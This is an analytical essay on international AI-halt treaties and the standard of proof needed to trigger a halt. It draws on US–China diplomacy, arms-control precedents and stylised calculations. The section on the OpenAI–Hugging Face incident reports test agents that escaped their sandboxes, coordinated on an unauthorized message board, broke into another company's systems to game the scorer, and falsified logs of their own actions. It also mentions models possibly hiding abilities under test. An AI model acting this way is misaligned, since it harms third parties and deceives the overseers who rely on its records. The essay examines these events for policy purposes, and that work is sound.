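President Trump has mostly opposed limits on AI. In September he dismissed warnings about an existential threat as a "sick conspiracy" to help China in the race (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). He also told reporters that month that "Whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November he spoke against global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). But he accepts some safeguards, such as those in the White House Accord.

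President Xi Jinping talks much more about control. At the White House on 24 September he said the two countries should ensure that AI's development "is always under human control". The headline of The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) contrasts his call for safeguards with Trump's resistance to curbs. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. China might therefore be reluctant to sign a text drafted by a smaller group in Paris, however loosely worded.

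A government can endorse the goal of human control without limiting any training run. When Xi described the dialogue he wanted with Trump, he spoke of guarding against "the misuse or malicious use of AI", which is harm people do with AI. The invented halt clause concerns a model that escapes from its developer, and neither leader has suggested stopping training if such an escape becomes possible.

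The two governments also reacted similarly to the recent calls from AI companies to slow down. Trump saw a plot to help China, while the Chinese leadership and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. Both complained about who would gain from a slowdown, not about how much evidence should be needed to start one. Both have since softened their language.

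### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi have agreed with each other on some things that they would not sign in a larger group. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, they agreed that their governments would talk about AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's state visit in September, they announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Bessent later said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

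Shared testing methods could be very useful to a future fact-finder. The incident channel is less developed. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it, or what the governments would tell each other. Leaving these questions open probably made the channel easier to announce, since neither government had to promise to report any particular embarrassing incident.

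The next exchange was due in November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th, and Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue. Afterwards he said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" but doesn't list them.

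Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue, so whether the November exchange took place depends on whether a conversation between the two presidents counts as a session. Nobody is likely to quarrel about this, because the answer has few consequences, but the same uncertainty would be much more serious if a missed meeting triggered a penalty.

The military understanding has a similar gap. Bessent said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes, and that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first statement would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

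In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had made a narrower statement, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Its scope was fairly clear, and both governments accepted it, presumably because neither wanted to hand that decision to a machine. The two governments can evidently agree on clear wording when it requires them to give up little.

### "Super intelligence" and "AI"

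The two governments published the September agreement separately. They set up what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents". The English version from China's State Council calls these an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". A commentary from the Chinese state news site China Economic Net uses *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary Chinese term for AI.

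The White House said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term. The Chinese text doesn't use it, so the two sides seem to have disagreed about the name, or at least about whether they had settled it. The texts also differ slightly on timing, with the next exchange due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one.

The mismatch between "SI" and "AI" is a difference of terms rather than constructive ambiguity. American officials use "super intelligence" for the whole technology, including systems far less capable than people, so for now the two terms refer to the same thing. The mismatch doesn't yet change what anyone must do, unlike the one between the English and French texts of Resolution 242. The simplest explanation is that Trump dislikes the word "artificial" or the abbreviation and that Beijing saw no reason to adopt his replacement.

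It could become an ambiguity later. Most researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people, and so does the bill in Congress to ban it. Suppose an American model of ordinary ability attacks a Chinese hospital's computers. A future U.S. administration that didn't want to discuss the attack could say the channel didn't apply because no superintelligence was involved. China could cite its own text to argue that any AI incident counts. Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen without defining it, according to BigGo Finance, so they have not resolved this difference.

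To show that the difference was constructive, we would need evidence that the negotiators saw these two scopes, disagreed about them and used separate texts to avoid choosing. The word "incident", which neither version defines, is a better candidate for constructive ambiguity because both governments have an obvious reason to want some choice over what they report.

### Autonomous weapons

Negotiators on autonomous weapons left open a different question, whether their rules would be legally binding. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to begin developing international rules for weapons that select and attack targets without human control, and gave experts two years to draw up a text, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement,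 and Russia also resisted binding rules.

States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so either the United States or China could have blocked the mandate, and neither did. States that wanted a treaty could accept the mandate as a step toward one, and states that opposed a treaty could accept it without promising to join one. The mandate is probably the best recent evidence that leaving out the hardest question can keep both countries in an agreement about military technology.

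However, after 13 years of discussion, they accepted only more negotiation, and they will still have to settle the question of binding force when the experts finish. An AI halt with an unstated standard of proof would differ because the binding duty would already exist, and governments would be uncertain only about when it began.

### How silence could help

A halt treaty could be easier to accept if it didn't state a standard of proof, because neither government would have to concede in advance that its rival's evidence could stop its own training. An American president could tell voters that training would stop only after overwhelming proof, and Chinese leaders could say they would never submit to an accusation they considered political. If the treaty required only a balance of probabilities, both governments would have to explain why 51 percent certainty was enough to shut down some of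 their most valuable projects.

A simple calculation shows when this would matter. Let *B* be what a government gains from a treaty that can stop its rival, and let *t* be the chance, as that government sees it, that the treaty will stop its own training needlessly. As before, *H* is the cost of a needless halt. Let *S* be the cost of accepting any halt treaty at all, such as letting foreign inspectors into data centres. The government will sign if

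*B* > *t* × *H* + *S*.

Suppose that *B* is 10, *H* is 40 and *S* is 2, in whatever units the government uses to compare them. If the treaty sets the standard at the balance of probabilities, the government sees a 30 percent chance of a needless halt. Its expected loss from signing is then 14, which is more than *B*, so it refuses. If the treaty states no standard and the government expects its own stricter reading to prevail, it might put the chance at 10 percent. The expected loss falls to 6, which is less than *B*, so it signs.

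If the agreement leaves the standard unstated, the United States and China can each sign expecting their own reading of it to prevail. The more confident each is of winning a later argument about the standard, the more likely both are to sign, and leaders of powerful states tend to be confident about such arguments.

### Why exact terms might attract more support

Silence can also reduce *B*, because a text that lets a government resist a weakly supported finding lets its rival do the same. Suppose the government in the example decides that this halves the value of being able to stop its rival, from 10 to 5. It still expects to lose 6 by signing, so it now refuses, even though silence has made its own training less likely to be interrupted.

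A government that fears cheating might therefore ask for more detail about what evidence inspectors could demand, how long the other side could delay and how much proof would settle a dispute. The United States and China have plenty of reasons for such fears. In November, Bessent said that "dangerous" Chinese AI models were being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American labs to keep their lead. A few days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes the disputes over chips and export controls as unresolved.

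Leaving the standard unstated might also increase *t* instead of reducing it, if the government distrusts the inspectorate that would choose the standard. The government would then prefer a precise high standard to an unstated one, especially if it expected to train the largest models and so to face the most findings.

The US Senate could also make it hard to leave the standard unstated. Before consenting to a halt treaty, senators would surely ask what evidence could stop American training. If officials gave a definite answer, China would hear it, and the Senate could hold later presidents to it with a condition like the one it attached to the INF Treaty. If officials refused to answer, they would give the treaty's opponents an easy argument, as the missing definition in the nuclear test ban did.

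A president could avoid the two-thirds vote by making a political commitment or an executive agreement, as President Obama did in the Iran deal. The standard could then stay unstated for longer, but the next president could leave the agreement more easily, so China might doubt that the United States would still be bound when the evidence arrived. China's leaders face no comparable risk that their legislature will reject a treaty they support.

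### When the halt itself is the obstacle

In the calculation above, leaving the standard of evidence unstated affects only part of the bargain, and *S* can be so large that no wording helps. A government that loses 12 by accepting any halt and gains only 10 from restraining a rival will refuse even if the chance of a needless halt is zero.

The two governments' public statements fit this explanation best. Trump talks about winning, and his officials about keeping the lead. Chinese leaders support human control of AI but not a halt, and they suspect that a slowdown would preserve an American advantage. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

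The refusals to sign the Paris Call also suggest that an unstated standard would not bring the United States and China to sign. The Call specified no evidence that could trigger a halt to training, so neither government could have objected to the level of proof. Vague wording was not enough to get them to sign, but the refusals don't show why. The governments may have disliked the host, distrusted multilateral rules in general or preferred direct talks.

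Public statements are also hard to interpret because governments have not begun to negotiate a halt, and they may see no reason to argue about standards of proof until they do. If the United States and China ever accept a halt in principle, the standard could become the main dispute within weeks.

### Telling the explanations apart

The clearest test of whether the standard of proof matters would be to let the most reluctant government write it. If American negotiators rejected a treaty that required proof beyond reasonable doubt, with the burden on whoever wanted the halt, they could hardly be refusing for fear of a halt based on weak evidence, and we could conclude that they objected to the halt, the fact-finder or the inspections. If they accepted that treaty but rejected one that required a balance of probabilities, the standard would clearly matter to them. It would then be worth finding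 out whether they and the Chinese would both accept a text that named neither standard.

Drafts of the treaty would help answer this question even if the talks failed. Diplomats usually put square brackets around words they have not agreed on. If "clear and convincing" stayed in brackets until the last week and was deleted just before both delegations accepted the text, leaving the standard unstated probably helped. If the brackets were around the duty to stop training, removing the standard would not have been enough. Requests for more detail about inspections, computer chips and deadlines would suggest that the delegation making them was worried about cheating.

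We could also look at how each government's position changes with circumstances. A government that mainly fears cheating should become more willing to sign as inspectors get better at checking data centres, while one that mainly wants to win the race should care more about who is ahead. An unstated standard would have its best chance of bringing the two governments together if a serious accident made both more willing to stop training while they still disagreed about how much proof to require.

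The incident channel offers a smaller test much sooner. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their officials could use the occasion to write down what counts as an incident and how sure a government must be before it reports one. If they try and cannot agree even on that, an exact standard for a halt is probably out of reach for now. Success would be weaker evidence that such a standard is within reach, because a government gives up far less by making a phone call than by stopping a training run.

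## What would an unstated standard cost once evidence of danger appeared?

If governments signed a halt treaty with no standard of proof, the omission would start to cause problems when inspectors first brought them worrying evidence. A short calculation can illustrate how that harm compares with the benefit of extra signatures, though its numbers are invented.

### Three states with different thresholds

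Recall that a government should accept a halt when the probability of danger is above *H*/(*H* + *D*), where *H* is the cost of a needless halt and *D* that of a missed danger. Three imaginary states could have these thresholds:

| State | Needless halt (*H*) | Missed danger (*D*) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Even-handed | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Reluctant | 4 | 1 | 80% |

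The reluctant state might be one that fears losing its lead in AI.

If the two possible errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, the figure lawyers conventionally attach to the balance of probabilities. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, rejects that convention and argues that the standard is a ratio between the probabilities of competing accounts. Inspectors might think it 40 percent likely that a model can escape, 30 percent likely that a flaw in the simulation let it out, and 30 percent likely that the result was a fluke. Danger would then be the most likely single explanation, but still less than 50 percent likely. Even a treaty that names the balance of probabilities could therefore leave something to argue about, though much less than one that names no standard.

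If the treaty states a standard, all three governments are supposed to apply it. Otherwise, each can apply its own, and a halt that needs all of them to stop will begin only when the probability passes 80 percent, the highest of the three thresholds. Between 10 and 80 percent, at least one government will want to stop and at least one will refuse, even though they agree about the evidence.

This assumes that no fact-finder can impose a standard on the reluctant state. A trusted inspectorate might choose a 50 percent standard, just as the investigators of chemical attacks in Syria chose their own standard, and leaving it out of the treaty would then do little harm. But a halt fails if either the United States or China rejects the finding, so it is safer to plan for the most reluctant government's threshold.

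### Dangers caught and false alarms

To see how much the higher threshold matters, assume that the inspectors' probabilities are accurate, so that 30 percent of the models they rate at 30 percent really are dangerous. Assume also that every rating from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, which makes half of all the models they assess dangerous. If a halt begins above a threshold *k*, the chance that a model is dangerous and also sets off a halt is

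∫ₖ¹ *p* d*p* = (1 − *k*²)/2.

Half of the models are dangerous, so dividing this by one half gives the chance that a real danger leads to a halt, 1 − *k*². The same steps with 1 − *p* in place of *p* give the chance that a harmless model leads to a halt, (1 − *k*)².

| Threshold | Real dangers that lead to a halt | Harmless models that lead to a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 81% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
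| 80% | 36% | 4% |

Raising the standard from 50 to 80 percent removes most of the false alarms, but the governments miss nearly two-thirds of the real dangers instead of a quarter.

A treaty stops nothing unless states sign it, so the chance of signature matters too. Counting only the dangers caught, a vague text must be about 2.08 times (0.75/0.36) as likely to be signed as a text with a 50 percent standard to lead to a halt as often. If the explicit text has a 30 percent chance of being signed, it leads to a halt in 22.5 percent of dangerous cases on average (0.30 × 0.75), and the vague text needs a 62.5 percent chance to do as well (0.625 × 0.36). If the explicit text has better than a 48 percent chance, a vague text cannot match it even if certain to be signed.

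The United States and China have signed some vague AI texts and refused others, which gives little reason to expect that leaving the standard unstated would double the odds of their signing a halt treaty. However, nobody has offered them a halt treaty, with or without a stated standard.

The figure of 2.08 also depends on how often each rating comes up. Suppose low ratings are more common, with frequency falling steadily from a peak at 0 to nothing at 100 percent. Half of all dangers then lead to a halt under a 50 percent standard, but only about 10 percent do under an 80 percent standard, so the vague text has to be 4.8 times as likely to win the signatures. If the pattern is reversed and high ratings are more common, the figure falls to 1.8. Early evidence of danger will probably be weak more often than strong, which would make the case for the vague text weaker than 2.08 implies.

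### Counting the needless halts

The comparison so far leaves out false alarms, which are the reluctant state's main worry. The next table counts both kinds of mistake and shows each state's average gain per assessed model, compared with having no treaty, in that state's own units of loss.

| State | Written standard of 50% | Unstated standard, in effect 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | +3.25 | +1.60 |
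| Even-handed | +0.25 | +0.16 |
| Reluctant | −0.125 | +0.10 |

The reluctant state is better off with no treaty than with a written standard of 50 percent, so it has good reason to refuse the explicit text and sign the vague one. This is the strongest argument for leaving the standard out. The other two states would prefer the written standard if they could get it. The even-handed state values avoiding needless halts, which the higher threshold does, so for that state the vague text now has to be only 1.56 times as likely as the written one to win the signatures.

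But the reluctant state can gain from signing even if the threshold is below 80 percent, as long as *k* is above (*H* − *D*)/(*H* + *D*), which is 60 percent for its costs. A written standard of 70 percent would therefore leave it better off than no treaty, and 51 percent of real dangers would lead to a halt instead of 36 percent. So a government that refuses one written standard might accept another.

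### What the calculation leaves out

A halt treaty could be worth signing even if it never halted anything. Inspectors would visit data centres, governments would report accidents, and laboratories in different countries would learn to test models in the same way. Suppose these benefits are worth as much as catching another 20 percent of dangers. The vague text would then need a 51 percent chance of signature, rather than 62.5 percent, to match an explicit text with a 30 percent chance. If the benefits are worth much more than that, the standard of proof matters less than getting a treaty signed.

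Arms control has to reassure the states that comply and deter those that might cheat (Chayes 2021). A vague text that leaves a high standard unstated makes both harder.

When inspectors examine a model and training continues, people may take this as a sign that the model is safe. In the calculation, the chance that such a model is dangerous anyway is *k*/2. That is 25 percent with a threshold of 50 percent, and 40 percent with a threshold of 80 percent, which is not much below the 50 percent that applied before the inspection. Laudan (2016) makes the same point about criminal trials, where an acquittal under a demanding standard means little more than that nobody has proved guilt. People usually know that criminal courts demand a great deal of proof, but if a treaty does not state its standard, they can't tell how reassured to be when training isn't halted.

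Deterrence weakens because developers can also estimate the chance of a halt. A company might consider a shortcut that would make its model dangerous. If it takes the shortcut, it gains 1 if training continues and loses 1 if governments stop the run. When 75 percent of dangers lead to a halt, the company expects to lose 0.5 by taking the shortcut, so it doesn't. When only 36 percent do, it expects to gain 0.28. The higher threshold therefore stops fewer dangerous models and encourages companies to build more of them.

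A low standard has a similar drawback, because it can discourage harmless projects. In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2011) analyses this trade-off between deterring harm and discouraging useful activity, and finds that the best level of proof depends on almost entirely different factors from those behind the traditional standards. The formula *H*/(*H* + *D*) is incomplete even for a single government, because it assumes that the standard doesn't affect which projects are attempted.

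The calculation assumes that a halt begins as soon as the evidence passes the threshold, but disputes over missile signals and Iran's nuclear work lasted for years. American officials have traditionally judged a verification system by whether it can reveal militarily significant cheating in time for a response, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing*. A system can meet that test without providing certainty, provided it works quickly enough. If arguments about the unstated standard make more than 37.5 percent of its halts come too late, the vague text cannot match an explicit one with a 30 percent chance of signature, even if every state is certain to sign the vague text. Governments could still dispute the facts under a written standard, so the comparison should count only the extra delay caused by leaving the standard unstated.

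### Why better inspections may not remove the doubt

Governments might hope to avoid the problem by improving their tests. If the evidence were conclusive, the cautious, even-handed and reluctant states would all reach the same decision without needing to know the standard.

*Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) shows why Reagan administration officials were wrong to ask for arms control verification that would leave as little ambiguity as possible. Ambiguity here means doubt about the facts, not unclear treaty language. An inspecting government's doubt depends partly on how good its instruments are and partly on how likely it thought cheating was before it looked. Better instruments make the other side less willing to cheat, so the inspecting government has more reason to suspect that an alarm is false.

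O'Neill works this out as a game between a state that may cheat and an observer that must decide whether to accuse it. The observer has a single indicator, which gives either an alarm or an all-clear. One example compares two systems:

| | Original system | Improved system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm if the state cheats | 30% | 76% |
| Chance of an alarm if it complies | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that it cheats | 53% | 12% |
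| Chance that it has cheated, given an alarm | 63% | 50% |
| Chance that it has cheated, given an all-clear | 50% | 3% |

The improved system is better for the observer because cheating is much rarer and an all-clear is now some evidence of compliance. But after an alarm, the probability of guilt is 50 percent, which leaves the observer as uncertain as possible.

O'Neill's rule for when to accuse can be rearranged into the formula for the halt threshold, with a false accusation in place of a needless halt. In this example, the observer considers the two mistakes equally bad, so its threshold is also 50 percent. The better system has left the observer exactly at that threshold, where accusing and staying silent are equally good choices. A stated standard could therefore be most useful when inspections are working well.

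The argument applies only partly to AI. In O'Neill's model, the inspected state chooses whether to cheat. Good tests might similarly discourage a developer from choosing to take risks, but a developer can also train a dangerous AI model by accident. Better tests would do less to deter such accidents, so alarms about them would be less doubtful. O'Neill's model is also deliberately simple and is not meant to produce numerical predictions.

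The history of Soviet-American accusations suggests that uncertain facts deserve at least as much attention as unclear duties. O'Neill classified twelve violations or likely violations that the Reagan administration alleged in 1987. Six disputes were mainly about facts, two were about the meaning of treaty language, two involved both, and two fitted neither group. A standard of proof would have been relevant to at least the eight that involved facts.

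O'Neill also discusses earlier work by the game theorist Michael Maschler, who showed that an inspector can gain by openly committing to a strategy before it sees the evidence. But the inspector may later prefer to break that commitment, for example to save a treaty it values, so O'Neill doubts that such commitments are credible unless something forces the inspector to keep them. Writing a standard into a treaty would be one way to commit in advance, but governments would still need a reason to obey it.

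### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 governments received some evidence of danger from an AI system. OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could hack, in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet and mostly apart from each other. The models got around both restrictions, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed them to do this, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

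METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents (separate running copies of the models) used an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have mainly been trying to cheat on the test. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about how the automated scorer worked. They put much of this effort into fooling a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

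OpenAI and METR broadly agree on these facts and on the main cause, an unusually persistent model that OpenAI used only internally. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, points out that European rules may not cover such a model. A halt treaty that applied only to released products would not cover it.

Warning signs appeared well before the attack. In late May an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI's security staff repaired the affected system. The leaders who handled the outage did not know how significant the agents' communication was, and testing resumed. The security alert that led OpenAI to discover what had happened came on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after the first signs and three days after Hugging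 Face had disclosed the break-in.

### What tests of AI can prove

The incident illustrates several reasons why governments could dispute the results of AI tests, even when nobody is acting in bad faith.

Tests can understate what models can do. OpenAI's test was meant to measure agents working alone, but METR believes the group of agents achieved things that even very long-running individual agents could not have. A good measurement of one agent would have missed this. The test's 898 tasks also included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those may have no solution, so failing them shows little about a model's ability.

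Models may also behave differently because they know they are being tested. OpenAI found that agents often reasoned about how the test would score them and changed their behaviour accordingly. Some tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found successful falsification, all of it small in scale, in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. An inspector would have to establish that such records were genuine before relying on them as evidence. A model that reasons about its score could also hide a dangerous ability if it expected a high score to lead to restrictions.

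Conversely, a developer can argue that a test exaggerates the danger. OpenAI's models were running with fewer safeguards than its public products have, so that the company could find out what the models could do. Critics could say this was the honest way to measure danger, while defenders could say that no customer would ever use the models in that condition.

Another problem is that the company under investigation may control the evidence. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the dates that they could investigate, and the earlier incidents during training were out of scope. It could also remove any non-public information from their report, although METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The investigators had so much material that they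 gave much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents".

METR's investigators acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an accident, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their findings and praise OpenAI for sharing more data when they asked. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, still drew attention to what the company had not disclosed. Treaty inspectors with a legal right to the data would be in a stronger position, but inspectors from a rival country would probably meet more resistance than three invited researchers from California's AI community.

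Finally, governments would interpret even perfect records in light of what they already believed. O'Neill gives the rule for updating a belief, which is easiest to use with odds. The new odds of danger are the old odds multiplied by how many times likelier the test result is if the danger is real. Suppose a result is four times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one. A government that had put the probability of danger at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, would move to even odds, or 50 percent. A government that began at 50 percent would move to 80 percent. Both would have reasoned correctly from the same result. The earlier calculation left out this source of disagreement because it gave every state the same accurate probability, and a written standard of proof would not remove it.

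### One incident, many conclusions

OpenAI first understood the incident mainly as a security problem but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*). It called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, suggested on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last such warning we get.

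Others thought this language let the company off too lightly. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames the company for neglecting basic engineering practices that could have prevented the incident. Khlaaf thinks talk of the models' autonomy or intent conveniently lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. A commentary in Lawfare found OpenAI's account of the incident more revealing than the models' behavior, since the company described neither negligence nor a badly configured sandbox. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) classed the incident as the kind of accident that complex systems tend to produce in ordinary operation.

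The choice between these explanations has legal consequences. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour rather than the test environment and management's decisions could end up making the company's defence for it.

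President Trump moved away from restrictions over the summer. In late July he said his administration was considering controls but had to stay ahead of China (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*). By mid-September he was complaining that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue*), which is a claim that danger is unlikely. He also said on that occasion that whoever wins with AI wins, which implies that a halt would sacrifice a great deal. Each belief gives a government that holds it a separate reason to refuse a halt.

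The heads of several leading AI companies, by contrast, said development should slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, comparing AI with commercial aviation, where the public does not tolerate crashes. If governments took the same attitude to AI, *D* would be very large and their threshold very low.

### Would the treaty have worked in July?

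The invented halt clause would not clearly have applied to the incident, because breaking into another company's computers is not the same as copying a model onto them. The inspectors would have had to estimate how likely it was that a model capable of the break-in could also do the copying.

If they had been following events from inside OpenAI, they might have put the probability at 15 percent in late May, 40 percent after the outage in early July, and 65 percent on 20 July, when OpenAI linked the attack on Hugging Face to its agents. The cautious state would have asked for a halt in May, and the even-handed state would have joined it in late July. The reluctant state would not have agreed at all, so with no stated standard, training would have continued.

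A written standard of 50 percent would have required a halt on 20 July. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, though it could have given governments time to examine the model before developers trained stronger ones. To prevent the attack, the treaty would have needed either a standard low enough for the signs from May to trigger a halt or inspectors who understood those signs better than OpenAI's managers did.

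If a treaty needed every major power to stop, the power that demanded the most evidence of danger would decide the outcome, even if nobody else shared its threshold. In September, Gold (2026) argued in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that the Trump administration and its allies were nearly alone in wanting AI development to accelerate without government rules. Under such a treaty, the administration could still have blocked a halt.

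A written standard also would not have settled what kind of problem the incident was. If Khlaaf is right, the obvious remedy is better sandboxes, and stopping every large training run in the world would be excessive. But if Cotra is right, similar models elsewhere could do something worse. Inspectors would have to decide which explanation the evidence supported before they could say how likely the danger was.

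The incident tested one real promise to halt, the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework about models at the "Critical" level. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued that the attack seemed to fit the framework's description of a Critical model in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not respond when Platformer's reporter asked whether it did, but told *Fortune* it was conducting a thorough review. OpenAI later disclosed that it had locked away the internal model and delayed some of its most advanced training runs. Those steps may have been sensible, but they do not show whether the company thought its promise required them.

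## Can a treaty keep its signatories and still have a trigger that works?

Negotiators who can't agree on a standard of proof don't have to leave it out. Governments have got around similar disagreements by limiting something they could measure, deciding by vote, allowing members to leave, or finishing the text later. Each approach requires a reluctant state to give something up, and each can fail.

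### A limit that anyone can measure

If a treaty stops training at a fixed amount of compute, as several drafts propose, nobody has to judge how dangerous a model is. Arms control has many precedents. Inspectors ordered Iraq to destroy its Al Samoud 2 missiles because they exceeded a range limit of 150 kilometres, and did not first have to prove what Iraq meant to do with them. For AI, inspectors could count chips, which are expensive and come from a few factories, and estimate how much training those chips had done.

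A limit like this would let a reluctant state join without trusting a rival's opinion of its models, but the state would have to stop at the limit even if nothing had gone wrong, and let outsiders watch its computers. MIRI's draft would ban any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities.

The main problem is that compute is a poor guide to danger. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains MIRI's draft, concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, so they chose a low limit. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, list other proposals with thresholds for regulating models from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

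A fixed limit also becomes looser as developers find better methods. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. After three years, a developer could do with 10²⁴ FLOP what used to take 2.7 × 10²⁵, which is more than OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4. Some researchers therefore favor revising the limit every couple of months. At each revision, governments would have to argue again about which models are dangerous, this time by arguing over where to set the limit.

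Scholefield and colleagues use compute only as an "initial filter" to select models for closer inspection. Compute is better suited to this job, but somebody still has to decide what the inspection shows.

### Counting votes

A treaty can also let each member apply its own standard of proof and specify how many members must be convinced. The treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear testing both do this for inspections, but in opposite ways.

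Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The treaty's executive council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all its members vote against it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. Diplomats call this a red-light rule, because the inspection goes ahead unless the council stops it.

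Under the green-light rule in the *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), an inspection can go ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 council members approve it within 96 hours of the request.

China nearly refused to sign the test ban over this number. *Unfinished Business*, a history of the talks published by the UN's disarmament research institute, recounts that the chairman, Jaap Ramaker, proposed a simple majority, or 26 votes. The United States could accept that, but China wanted two-thirds, or 34, because it feared being outnumbered on the council by America and its allies. The Chinese ambassador, Sha Zukang, called the issue "make or break". He eventually offered three-fifths, after checking that Britain, France and Russia would agree. The Americans gave way because they didn't want China to join India in walking out, and the two sides settled on 30. This was the only substantive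 change to the chairman's final draft.

The negotiators satisfied China with an exact number of votes, only four more than the number it had rejected. China signed the treaty, but twenty years later ADST (2016), an American archive of diplomats' recollections, still listed China and the United States among the states that had not ratified it.

A voting rule implies a standard of proof, which depends on who sits on the council. Suppose all the members see the same evidence but differ in how likely a violation must be before they support an inspection, with their thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. A rule that needs 30 of 51 votes then allows an inspection when the probability of a violation reaches about 59 percent, the threshold of the 30th most easily convinced member. The table applies the same method to other rules, including a red-light rule that Iran proposed for the test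 ban.

| Rule | Members needed for the inspection to go ahead | Implied standard |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's red light (three-quarters to stop) | 13 of 51 | 25% |
| Chemical weapons treaty | 11 of 41 | 27% |
| Ramaker's simple majority | 26 of 51 | 51% |
| Test ban as adopted | 30 of 51 | 59% |
| China's two-thirds | 34 of 51 | 67% |

The figure for chemical weapons is especially rough because the council is supposed to look for abuse of the procedure, not weigh the evidence.

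Real council members tend to vote with their allies, so a reluctant state would have to accept that its rival's allies might outvote it. It could even lose its vote, as Russia did in 2023 when members of the OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation, voted it off the council for the first time, according to FDD (2024). The United States and China would presumably insist on permanent seats in any halt treaty, and MIRI's draft starts with a council of only those two. On a council of two, a green-light rule that needs both votes to start a halt lets either country block every halt. A red-light rule that needs both votes to stop a halt lets either country impose one, much as the Iran snapback did. With only two votes, no threshold falls between these rules, so the council would need other members for a voting rule to be useful.

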